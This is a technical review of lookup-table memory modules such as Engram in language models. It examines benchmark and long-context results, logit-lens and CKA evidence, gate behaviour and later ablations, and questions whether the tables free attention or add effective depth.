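For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained the baseline and Engram models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The Engram model has 55 routed experts instead of the baseline's 72, and uses the parameters saved for a 5.7-billion-parameter lookup table. Both models therefore have 26.7 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active parameters. A third model also has 55 routed experts, but its table has 18.5 billion parameters, which makes the model larger overall without adding active parameters.

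| Test | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, facts about named entities | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| CCPM, matching classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
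| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The model with the 5.7-billion-parameter table beat the baseline on all 27 benchmarks in the study, including those omitted here. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though many of the benchmarks measure similar skills.

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the gains in reasoning, which they expected less than gains in knowledge. BBH rose by 5.0 points and TriviaQA by only 1.9. They think that using the table for recall frees more of the network for reasoning. But the largest gain, 7.5 points, was on the poetry test, where recognising fixed phrases plausibly helps directly. A better score on a reasoning benchmark could also reflect better understanding of the words in the question.

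Independent evidence for the general benefit is positive but limited. Zheng and colleagues reduced the routed experts in a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 to 12 and used the freed parameters for their own version of Engram. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 51.5 to 52.3 percent. But the matrices that read out the table added about 40 million active parameters, nearly a tenth of the model's active total, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. This objection is weaker for the 27-billion-parameter Engram model, where the corresponding matrices have roughly 33 million parameters, less than 1 percent of the active total.

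### Why match the models on loss?

Cheng and colleagues pre-trained the models on segments of 4,096 tokens, then extended the context to 32,768 tokens by training for another 5,000 steps on 30 billion tokens of long text. For this extension they used YaRN, which rescales the rotary position encoding so that a model can handle longer distances between tokens than it was previously trained on.

The researchers wanted to separate the effect of the table from that of being a better model in general. They pre-trained the Engram model for 50,000 steps, also saving versions at 41,000 and 46,000 steps, and gave all three the same long-context training. Later versions generally did better at long context even though the architecture was identical, so the finished Engram model's advantage over the baseline could come from its lower pre-training loss. For the main comparison, they therefore chose the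 version saved at 46,000 steps, whose pre-training loss of 1.63 equals that of the finished baseline.

The table gives all their results. Lower is better for LongPPL, and higher for RULER. The losses are those before the long-context training.

| Test at 32k tokens | No table, 50k steps (loss 1.63) | Engram, 41k steps (1.66) | Engram, 46k steps (1.63) | Engram, 50k steps (1.62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
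| LongPPL: books | 4.38 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.14 |
| LongPPL: research papers | 2.91 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| LongPPL: code | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.44 |
| LongPPL: long written-out reasoning | 14.16 | 14.26 | 13.59 | 13.41 |
| RULER: single needle | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| RULER: multi-key | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| RULER: multi-value | 92.7 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| RULER: multi-query | 84.2 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
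| RULER: variable tracking | 77.0 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| RULER: common-word extraction | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| RULER: frequent-word extraction | 73.0 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| RULER: question answering | 34.5 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

At equal loss, the Engram model gained 12.8 points on multi-query retrieval, 10.2 on variable tracking and 25.6 on frequent-word extraction. LongPPL fell by 2 to 4 percent, which matters because it covers natural text. Multi-key retrieval rose by only one point, common-word extraction stayed close to zero, and single-needle retrieval fell from 100 to 97.6.

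LongPPL improved steadily with more pre-training, but some RULER scores did not, even though Cheng and colleagues describe long-context performance as improving monotonically. Question answering fell from 44.0 to 37.5, then rose to 40.5. The least trained version also did best on the single-needle and frequent-word tasks.

### Where the gains fall

Engram's lookup table raised the variable-tracking score by 10 points but the multi-key retrieval score by only 1, even though the baseline's multi-key score of 88 left room for a larger gain. Sharpening attention directly helps multi-key retrieval more than variable tracking, and leaving more attention weight for distant tokens should do the same. So the table probably doesn't work mainly by reducing crowding within heads, though it might still free whole heads or layers for new work.

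Engram helped much more on the multi-query test, where the model has to return several answers, than on the multi-key test. *ARM* (2026), a paper on sparse attention, gives examples of both tests in which the texts follow the same template and only the question differs. The larger gain could mean that the model with Engram repeats the search more reliably or keeps better track of which answers it has already given. The comparison is only approximate, because the multi-key category also includes harder versions with many more distractors.

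Frequent-word extraction produced the largest gain, and the least trained Engram model already showed all of it. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) explains that the words in this task are random codes, which no model could have learned in training. But hashing works on any sequence of tokens, so the model retrieves the same sixteen rows each time a given three-token word appears. That may make the word easier to recognise and its repetitions easier to count. If so, the gain comes from better local recognition and doesn't require the lookup table to have freed any attention heads. This explanation is untested. One test would be to rerun the task with coded words that are each a single token.

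Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Cheng and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, and their scores seem to come from about 100 prompts per subtask. For example, every question-answering score is a multiple of 0.5, as two sets of 100 questions would produce. By comparison, *Voltic* (2026), a paper on recurrent memory, used 500 prompts for each combination of task and length.

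With 100 prompts per subtask, the standard error of a difference is cautiously estimated at about 2.6 points for multi-key retrieval and 4.8 for question answering. The changes of 1 and 3 points on these tasks are smaller than their standard errors. The standard error is at most 4 points for multi-query retrieval and 4.6 for frequent words, and the gains on both are clearly larger than that. The gain on variable tracking is less clear, at 10.2 points with a standard error of up to 5.4, but all three versions of the Engram model beat the baseline on it. These estimates cover only the variation from the choice of test prompts. Retraining a model from a different random start could change the scores further, and we can't tell by how much from one run of each model.

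### What equal loss controls for

Matching the models on loss addresses the objection that the Engram model is better at everything simply because it predicts text better, but the losses agree only to two decimals. The baseline's final loss was 1.634, and a loss that rounds to 1.63 could be as low as 1.625. The Engram model may therefore have kept an advantage of up to 0.009, three quarters of the 0.012 gap between the two models at the end of training.

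The version saved after 41,000 steps reduces this concern considerably. Its loss of 1.66 was clearly worse than the baseline's, and it had used only 82 percent of the baseline's computation. It still scored 5.3 points higher than the baseline on multi-query retrieval, 6.2 higher on variable tracking and 26.6 higher on frequent words, and matched it almost exactly on LongPPL. Better general predictive ability, at least as measured by loss, cannot explain these gains.

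But average loss is a coarse measure of ability, and *Cracks in the Foundation* found that it predicts long-context performance poorly. Two models can also have the same average loss but different losses on particular tokens. If the table lowers the loss on stock phrases, then at equal average loss the Engram model must do worse on other tokens. The comparison would then put Engram at a disadvantage on tasks that depend on those other tokens, but could favor it on tests built from repeated stock sentences, as many RULER tasks are.

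The equal-loss comparison also doesn't show which part of the module matters, because static lookup is only one of several changes. The Engram model adds a table, context-dependent gates and short convolutions to the baseline, and has 17 fewer experts per MoE layer. Cheng and colleagues also trained the table with a different optimiser from the rest of the network, at five times the learning rate. They describe the comparison as isolating the contribution of the architecture, and within the limits of single runs it largely does so for the architecture as a whole.

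A more specific control would keep the gates, the convolutions and the number of parameters but look up table entries using tokens from the wrong position. If long-context scores still rose, static lookup would not be the cause. Another test would vary the size of the table. If scores rise because the table relieves the layers of local work, a larger table that takes over more of that work should raise them further, up to some limit. The model with 18.5 billion table parameters was available for this test, but the long-context comparison does not include it.

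Even a perfect match could not show that attention heads were freed, because better keys alone could raise the scores. In the peer-reviewed version of July 2026, Cheng and colleagues rename the module Deep Sparse Embedding but still say that it frees depth and attention for higher-level reasoning. Evidence for that claim has to come from inside the models, for example from the team's measurements of effective depth and their test of switching the table off.

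### Other models and other tests

Yang and colleagues trained their own version of Engram in two transformers without mixture of experts, one with 340 million parameters and one with 1 billion. The lookup table added parameters instead of replacing existing ones, which should favour the models that had it. Yet their needle-in-a-haystack scores at about 8,000 tokens did not improve consistently. In the results table, the three tests get harder from left to right.

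| Model | Needle test 1 | Needle test 2 | Needle test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M, no table | 44.2 | 47.7 | 22.1 |
| 340M with Engram | 69.8 | 37.6 | 15.0 |
| 1B, no table | 47.5 | 72.8 | 25.7 |
| 1B with Engram | 45.8 | 75.2 | 16.6 |

On the hardest test, both models did worse with Engram. This is a reason for doubt, but not a refutation, because the models are much smaller than DeepSeek's and lack the four-branch residual stream. Yang and colleagues also placed their memory modules at layers 10 and 12 by default, so their Engram may have come too late to take over work from the early layers. They were also proposing a competing design, which looks better against a weak Engram baseline.

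Their results for that competing design complicate the argument about early layers. Long-context retrieval generally improved when they moved a single module from the earliest layers towards the middle of a 24-layer model, but a table that worked by relieving early layers should do best near the input. Scores also varied widely with the position of a second module, which suggests that needle tests on small models are unstable.

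Needle scores can also change without any change to the model. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested a model that uses linear attention, which reduces computation by compressing earlier text into a fixed-size memory. With the standard prompt, the model answered 37 percent of needle questions correctly. Adding a colon at the end of the prompt raised this to 46 percent, and ending the prompt with the exact words that precede the number in the text raised it to 53 percent. Full-attention models may be less sensitive, but a table that responds to exact sequences of two or three tokens could plausibly change how a model reacts to prompt wording. A comparison with only one prompt format would not distinguish this effect from better retrieval. Repeating the 27-billion-parameter comparison with several formats could test for it without new training.

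Tests on real documents give a better idea of what users would gain. *CARVE* (2026), a paper on linear attention, treats synthetic needles as a test of one retrieval skill and adds six tests on naturally occurring information, such as facts on drug labels. LongPPL has a similar role in the Engram comparison. Its improvement of 2 to 4 percent at equal loss is smaller than the headline RULER gains but harder to attribute to stock sentences. Engram also scores higher on the question-answering part of RULER in all three versions, but the results vary too much to estimate the size of the gain.

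Zheng and colleagues measured how the benefit changes with context length, using their own table with token-free addresses. They extended models with and without the table to 64,000 tokens of text from books and compared perplexity at different positions. The model with the table did better throughout, but its advantage was larger at short and medium lengths. If the table mainly helped by freeing attention for distant text, one would expect a larger advantage at long lengths. But perplexity mostly reflects tokens that need no distant context, so the average could hide a growing advantage on the few that do.

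A context of 32,768 tokens is also modest for a test of long-range work. *Learning how to Forget* builds RULER texts of about 256,000 tokens, eight times as long. At that length, an attention head has many more irrelevant tokens to ignore, while the table still supplies the same information about only the last few tokens. The 32,768-token results don't show whether the gains in multi-query retrieval and variable tracking would grow, persist or disappear at the longer length.

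## Measurements inside models trained with a lookup table

Cheng and colleagues argue that Engram works as if it made the network deeper, because the early layers no longer have to assemble names. To test this, they compared the layers of models with and without the lookup table, moved the table to different depths, recorded its gate values, and switched it off after training.

### Predictions that form earlier

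Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to get a provisional prediction from each layer, and measured how far it was from the model's final one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that Zheng and colleagues later used for their own table, it is

$$D_\ell = \sum_v p_{\text{final}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_\ell(v)},$$

where $p_\ell(v)$ is the probability that the lens gives token $v$ at layer $\ell$. The divergence always reaches zero at the last layer, so only the path to zero can differ between models. Both Engram models, with 5.7 and 18.5 billion table parameters, had a lower divergence than the baseline, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model with a table finishes composing features sooner.

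But a table can lower the divergence without sparing any layer its work. At "New York", the retrieved rows can add a vector $y$ that points towards "City". Leaving normalisation aside, the lens multiplies the residual stream $h$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and

$$W_U(h + y) = W_U h + W_U y,$$

so the table's guess goes straight into the scores. Suppose the model finally gives "City" a probability of 0.8, and the lens at layer 3 gives it 0.1. Counting all other tokens as one, the divergence is 1.36. If the table raises the score of "City" by 2.2, the probability at layer 3 becomes 0.5 and the divergence falls to 0.19, even if every layer does exactly what it did before. This is a likely thing for a table to learn, since even a transformer with no layers learns the odds of each token given the one before it.

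Cheng and colleagues do not report either test that would separate the two explanations: subtracting $y$ before applying the lens, or measuring the divergence only on tokens that the last three tokens do not predict.

Zheng and colleagues found a slightly different curve in Lngram, their table with addresses computed from the residual stream. At layer 1, before the table is applied, the divergence was higher than in the baseline. It then fell faster and stayed lower through most of the middle and later layers. The higher divergence at layer 1 may mean that the layer does less when a table follows it. In an ordinary model, the first layer may supply some of the next-token odds, which is less necessary if the table provides them one layer later. However, this result comes from a single training run, and the curve cannot show whether attention or the feed-forward block does less.

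*V-LUMEN* (2026) offers a partial reply to the objection about next-token odds. It adds a lookup memory for images at layers 2 and 8 of a vision-language model. Before layer 19, the lens showed no difference between the models with and without the memory. Both had the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded relative of KL), and neither ever had the correct answer as its top prediction. Over layers 19 to 26, the divergence was lower with the memory, by 0.036 on one benchmark and only 0.004 on the other. If the memory had written the answer directly into the residual stream, the effect should have appeared much earlier, so later layers probably had to process what it supplied. The reply is only partial because an image memory has little opportunity to learn which word follows which, and Engram's largest gap is in the early layers, where direct next-token guesses would appear.

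### Layers that resemble deeper layers

CKA, which compares how two layers group the same examples, does not use the unembedding matrix, so next-token guesses have no special weight in it. Cheng and colleagues took sentences from Few-NERD, a dataset with labelled names, and recorded the vectors at the last token of each name in both models. With $S_{i,j}$ as the CKA between layer $i$ of the baseline and layer $j$ of the Engram model, they computed

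$$a_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} S_{i,j}\; i}{\sum_{i \in I_j} S_{i,j}},$$

where $I_j$ contains the five baseline layers most similar to layer $j$. The result is a weighted average of their layer numbers. For layer 5 of the Engram model, it was about 12, and $a_j$ was greater than $j$ over a wide range of layers. By this measure, the table puts the model seven layers ahead.

The formula can produce a small shift even when a model is compared with an exact copy of itself. The five layers most similar to layer 1 are probably layers 1 to 5, whose average is 3. Later layers can shift too if vectors change quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards. Layer 5 may then resemble layers 6 to 9 more than layer 4, which gives an average of about 7. This could explain a shift of two layers, but not one of seven. Comparing two baselines trained from different random starts would show how much of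 the shift arises without a table, but neither Cheng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report this comparison.

CKA is also fragile because it gives most of its weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 10, and each has nine other directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to those in the other layer. Their CKA is

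$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10^2 + 9 \times 1^2} = \frac{100}{109} \approx 0.92,$$

although nearly half of the variance in each layer has no counterpart in the other. A table that strongly marks whether a name belongs to a person or a place could therefore make an early layer look like a later one, even if much of what the later layer has computed is still missing. Cheng and colleagues use an unbiased estimator of CKA, which corrects for the small number of examples in each batch but does not change this weighting.

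Even if the shift is real, assembling names is unlikely to account for all of it. Llama 2 7B assembles words of up to six pieces by layer 6, and Vicuna had assembled "Diana, Princess of Wales" at the same depth. The baseline has probably also assembled most names well before layer 12. In the layers between, it may be adding facts about the person or place, and a table that stores such facts would produce the same resemblance. In that case, the table takes over work from the feed-forward experts, and we can infer little about attention from the resemblance. A table should also help most at the last tokens of names. There may be no shift at all at the word "was" in the trial transcript, where the model has to search for the colour of the car.

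It is also unclear whether a model would make good use of seven extra layers. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Csordás, Manning and Potts titled *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* If an ordinary model's later layers mostly refine a prediction it has already made, reaching the same stage earlier helps little. Lad and colleagues' experiments give some support for this doubt, since deleting a single layer after the first usually did limited damage. The best evidence that the Engram model used extra depth is its higher scores on reasoning tests, but it could have scored higher because it knew more or understood the questions better.

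### Removing a layer

If a lookup table adds depth, a model with one should need fewer layers. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters. By CKA, several of its middle layers were most similar to baseline layers two to three positions deeper. The researchers also trained a 23-layer version with the table, which had slightly fewer parameters than the baseline, both in total and per token.

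| Test | No table, 24 layers | Lngram, 24 layers | Lngram, 23 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 24.4 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
| SciQ, science questions | 68.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| WinoGrande, resolving references | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 68.0 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| Average | 51.5 | 52.9 | 52.1 |

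The 23-layer model still had a higher average than the 24-layer baseline. The MMLU scores are not very informative, because guessing among the four answers gives 25 percent. Without MMLU, the averages are 58.2 for the baseline, 59.5 for the full Lngram model and 59.3 for the 23-layer Lngram model, so removing a layer lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

Removing a layer is a better test than CKA because it measures what the model can do. But any change that improves the model more than losing a layer harms it would pass this test, even if the change only adds knowledge. Zheng and colleagues did not include a 23-layer model without a table. If removing a layer lowers the baseline's scores as much as the Lngram model's, the table has not substituted for depth. They also removed only one layer, although their CKA result suggests that the model could spare two or three, and they list a single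 random seed. The model's WinoGrande score rose by 1.3 points when it lost a layer, which gives an idea of the noise.

None of the five tests requires long context, so a shortened model could do well on all of them even if it had lost the layer it needed to follow a chain of variables.

### Moving the table through the network

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the early-layer work by inserting the table at different depths in their 12-layer model. Layer 2 was best, and the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper. The best version's loss was 0.038 lower than the baseline's, partly because the table added parameters. The comparison between depths is fairer because all those models were the same size.

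But an early table would have an advantage even if it took over no layer's work. Eleven layers can use information added at layer 2, while only one can use information added at layer 12. Almost any useful information should therefore help more when added near the input, including facts that no early layer would have computed. The sweep results are consistent with the idea that early layers do local work a table can replace, but they would probably look similar even if early layers did no such work.

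The table's position within a layer may be more informative. Yang and colleagues tried inserting their factorised table before the attention heads, before the feed-forward block and inside it. Inserting it before the attention heads gave the best results on all their accuracy measures. This position lets the heads use the retrieved vectors in their queries and keys, as a one-step induction search requires. But it also lets the table's output pass through one more block, so the result is only weak evidence that the gain comes from better keys rather than earlier insertion.

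### When the gates open

In examples from the 27-billion-parameter model, Engram's gate opened at the last token of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", set phrases such as "By the way", and Chinese idioms and historical names. Static local lookup should happen at these tokens, but Cheng and colleagues displayed only the gates that best matched the completion of phrases. The model computes eight gates per token, one for each of four branches at two layers, and not all of them showed an interpretable pattern.

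Zheng and colleagues saw gate values peak at similar positions, reaching only 0.085 at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and 0.077 at "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales". Even with a small gate, the table's contribution may not be negligible, because training can make the stored vectors longer to compensate.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected much broader evidence in *Let the Gate Decide* by recording every lookup that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram, made on 4,000 questions about little-known subjects and on ordinary text. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate in the first module was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the two-token rows for "The" came up about half a million times, and those for "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times.

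The same held across ordinary English text. Chen, Li and colleagues measure a row's importance as roughly the squared size of what it adds to the residual stream. In the first module, rows that came up more than 1,000 times in the sample served 32 percent of two-token lookups but accounted for only 4.5 percent of importance. Rows that came up at most 100 times served 42 percent of lookups and accounted for 79 percent of importance. The tendency for gate size to fall as frequency rose was much weaker for four-token sequences and for Chinese.

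The table adds least at the most frequent patterns, where early layers would save the most work in total. This complicates the argument that the table relieves those layers of stereotyped text. Many frequent pairs, such as "of the", may need hardly any work to combine, so the table could still take over most of the work that matters. But its largest contributions are at rare names, where the model needs facts as well as a way to join the tokens.

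The gates also show how static the lookup is. In the first module, the identity of the row explained 92 percent of the variation in gate strength (on a logarithmic scale) among rows that came up at least five times in English text, so the tokens themselves largely determined how much the table contributed. In the second module, at layer 15, row identity explained 67 to 71 percent. For example, the squared gate for "a good" was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". At that depth, the module's contribution depends more on context, which a simple lookup cannot take into account.

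*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two models called Metis-1.6, describes n-gram tables whose gates closed completely during training. Removing the tables afterwards barely hurt performance, and the larger model did very slightly better without its table. The report attributes this to short convolutions in the first two layers, which already combine neighbouring tokens, so the table at layer 2 added more noise than information. If that is right, models learn to use a table for local work only when earlier layers have not already done that work with little computation. The report includes no run without the convolutions to confirm this.

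### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then set the table's output to zero in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. On factual tests, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original score, with TriviaQA lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the accompanying passage, it kept 81 to 93 percent.

Training with the table raised the TriviaQA score by only 2 points over the baseline, but removing the table from the trained model lowers the score by about 36 points, to about 15. An ordinary model can store most of the affected facts in its experts. Training with a table seems to have stored them in the table instead, or made the experts depend on the table to retrieve them.

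Switching off the table's output cannot distinguish these possibilities because the layers were never trained to work without it. As with Lad and colleagues' layer deletions, the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. A fact stored in an expert could become inaccessible because the router no longer selects that expert. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and emphasise factual recall and reading comprehension because the contrast there clearly exceeds the noise.

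Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on three released models in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*. One result shows how misleading the mismatch can be. Each entry gives the score with the table, then without it.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, facts about named entities | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| Natural Questions, factual search queries | 43.2 → 30.4 | 42.4 → 37.6 | 26.2 → 10.4 |
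| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.2 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 93.9 → 89.1 | 93.9 → 91.9 | 85.7 → 25.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval, programming | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's models repeat the pattern that Cheng and colleagues found. Without its table, LongCat-Flash-Lite fails at every task, and its reading comprehension falls to chance. Yang and colleagues note that LongCat uses its table to augment the input embeddings, so removing the table damages the input to every layer. A large drop can therefore mean only that the rest of the model depended on the table's signal, not that the table stores an ability such as arithmetic.

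The size of the drop also depends on the evaluation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 47 percent of its PopQA score in Han and colleagues' test, but only about 30 percent in Chen, Li and colleagues' test, where its starting score was higher, at 52.4. Both groups found a severe loss of factual knowledge, but Chen, Li and colleagues report that the answers remained well formed, which suggests that the model could still process language and had mainly lost facts. When they kept the tables but compressed them to about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular.

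There is fairly good evidence that these tables hold factual knowledge, especially about rare subjects, but much weaker evidence about how they affect attention. A model that still answers questions about a passage has working attention heads, but so does an ordinary model, so the test cannot show whether training with a table makes the heads search better or over longer distances.

The reading scores are weak evidence against the idea that early layers have stopped doing local work. Passages are full of names, set phrases and words split into pieces. If only the table handled these, switching it off should make the text hard to understand, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost only 5 points on Belebele with the table off. Its layers probably still assemble most words and phrases well enough to read, although they may do less of this than the layers of a model without a table. Another possibility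 is that many of the questions can be answered from a rough match between the question and the passage.

Switching the table off during a RULER test would be more informative. If training had turned local heads into long-range ones, those heads would keep their weights, and some of the advantage over the baseline might survive. If the table helps by putting better information into the keys, the advantage should disappear. Running the model without the table it was trained with would lower scores in both cases, so the result would be clear only if some advantage remained.

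Training a model from scratch with a useless table avoids the mismatch. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) includes such a model, which has the same extra pathway and gates but fixed random numbers in place of learned rows, so it has no learned content to look up. In image generation, Engram did not improve quality at equal parameter counts, and the paper's tests gave evidence against the explanation that the module retrieves stored content. This result may not apply to text, because language has far more fixed phrases than images do. Cheng and colleagues did not publish the same control for text.

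### Attention itself remains unmeasured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared attention distances or retrieval heads in matched models with and without a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues state that the table frees attention for global context, but they infer this from long-context scores and do not report where the heads attend. Zheng and colleagues make a similar statement based on lower perplexity.

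The methods for such a comparison already exist. The 27-billion-parameter models each have 960 heads to score, with 32 in each of 30 layers. Oskin's measure would show whether fewer heads attend mostly to the previous token when the model has a table. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues would show whether more heads copy from distant text. Busigin and Pinter's patching method would test whether the heads just after the table still carry the information that joins word pieces. This last test matters most for the claim that the table takes over work from attention heads, because a head can keep attending to the previous token after its output no longer matters.

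If the table frees attention heads from local pattern lookup, the early heads in a model with a table should do less of it, and long-range retrieval should increase elsewhere in the model. If the table only improves the keys, the early heads should change little, and the usual few percent of heads that do retrieval should attend to the correct tokens more often. An experimenter could test the second explanation by subtracting the table's contribution from the keys of the retrieval heads alone, leaving it in the rest of the model. If the gain on multi-query retrieval then disappeared, better keys would explain the gain, regardless of any change in the local heads.

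## Later ablations and released models that use lookup tables

Since Engram appeared in January 2026, several teams have trained their own lookup tables. Their experiments vary settings that Cheng and colleagues kept fixed in the 27-billion-parameter comparison, including the table's depth, its size and what it stores. Almost all of these experiments measure loss and performance on short benchmarks, so they are better evidence of what a table contributes in general than of how it affects long-context performance.

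### The same loss at layer 2 and layer 25

Alibaba's Qwen team published the most detailed ablations in August 2026, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The model's lookup table works much like Engram's, using several hashes of the last few tokens and a gate that depends on the context. The team kept the table's size fixed and tried placing it at different layers or splitting it between two.

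| Position of the table | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| Layer 3 | 1.543 | 46.8 |
| Layer 4 | 1.544 | 46.9 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |
| Layers 2 and 15 | 1.541 | 47.0 |
| Layers 2 and 25 | 1.540 | 47.8 |

The model without a table has fewer parameters than the others, which accounts for part of the drop from 1.585 to 1.541. The comparison between depths doesn't have this problem, and the team concludes that no depth is consistently best. Even at layers 4 and 10, the worst positions, adding the table produces a drop of 0.041, compared with 0.044 at the best.

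This counts against the idea that a table helps by taking over work from early layers. The early layers that assemble words and names can't use the output of a table at layer 25, so they still have to do all of that work. If reducing their work were the main source of the gain, most of the gain should have disappeared.

An early table should also do better because more layers can use its output. A late table may make up for this because some of what it stores, such as next-word odds, needs no further processing, and because its gate has more context to compare with the stored vector. Early and late tables might therefore reach the same loss for different reasons, although agreement to the third decimal would be something of a coincidence.

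The Engram sweep favoured layer 2, and the benefit shrank with deeper placement. The number of layers in the network doesn't obviously explain the disagreement with Qwen's result. The Engram sweep used 12 layers, and several of Qwen's other ablations use 28. If Qwen's placement models also had 28, layer 25 was proportionally about as deep as layer 11 in the Engram sweep.

The length of training is a more promising explanation. The Qwen team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, while the main Engram comparison used about 69. With more training, ordinary layers may learn to handle common phrases well, so the table would mainly contribute rare facts and next-word probabilities. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the four benchmarks used in both their short and long training runs, Lngram's average advantage was 1.5 points after 35 billion tokens and 0.5 after 140 billion.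 This evidence is thin because one of the four is MMLU, on which all these models score close to guessing.

The short convolutions in Qwen's recurrent layers, which already combine neighbouring tokens, are probably not the reason, because the Qwen team reports that the positions compare similarly in models with full attention.

Layer 2 averages half a point higher than layer 25 on the benchmarks. That difference is too small to rely on, since layers 2 and 3 differ by more than a point at nearly the same loss. The team chose layer 2 because it leaves time to fetch the rows during layer 1.

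The model with the table at layer 2 and the one with it at layer 25 would make an unusually good pair for a long-context test, because they have the same loss and number of parameters, but early layers can use the table only in the first. If relieving those layers of local pattern lookup helps with long-range work, the layer 2 model should score higher on RULER. Better keys for attention heads in the middle of the network would produce the same advantage, so a higher score would not show which explanation is right, but equal scores would count against both. The team reports only loss and short benchmarks for the pair.

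### Trading experts for rows, or adding rows

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports tests of a lookup table both as a replacement for other parameters and as an addition to them. In the replacement test, the team removed experts as it enlarged the table, keeping the total number of parameters constant. Loss was 1.202 with experts alone, 1.197 with a quarter of the parameters in the table, and 1.201 with half. Loss was lowest at about the same table share as in Engram, but the improvement of 0.005 is about a third of what Cheng and colleagues measured with the larger models in their allocation experiments.

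Benchmark scores did not improve overall. The average of the nine benchmarks was 58.5 with experts alone and 58.2 with a quarter of the parameters in the table. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7 and BBH from 65.7 to 65.5, while MATH rose from 46.0 to 46.6. Perplexity on text unlike the training data was 5.55 with or without the table. The 5-point BBH gain that Cheng and colleagues took as a sign that the table freed capacity for reasoning did not reappear in the Qwen team's models at equal size.

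To test larger tables, the team kept every expert and only added rows, so the models grew with the table. The sizes below are multiples of the tokenizer's 250,000-token vocabulary.

| Table size | Loss | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | C-Eval | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 50.2 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 37.4 | 65.1 | 57.1 | 71.8 | 53.3 |
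| 50× | 1.541 | 37.3 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 72.1 | 53.6 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 37.0 | 63.1 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 53.5 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 35.3 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 74.9 | 53.3 |

The smallest table brought nearly all of the benchmark improvement, including 5.9 points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The extra parameters are a simpler explanation for the mathematics gain than the table helping with reasoning, because the fixed-budget test showed no comparable gain. The two tests are only loosely comparable, since their models without a table have different losses (1.202 and 1.585) and so must differ in size, data or training.

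As the table grew from 20 to 200 times the vocabulary size, loss kept falling, but both mathematics scores dropped by about 2 points. The score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose by 3. The added rows seem to have stored more knowledge without freeing the layers any further for mathematics. Common phrases are unlikely to be the source of most of the table's benefit, because in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the most frequent patterns account for very little of what the table adds to the residual stream. This weakens a possible defense of the relief account, that the benchmarks leveled off because the smallest table already covers the common phrases and only these require much work from the layers in total.

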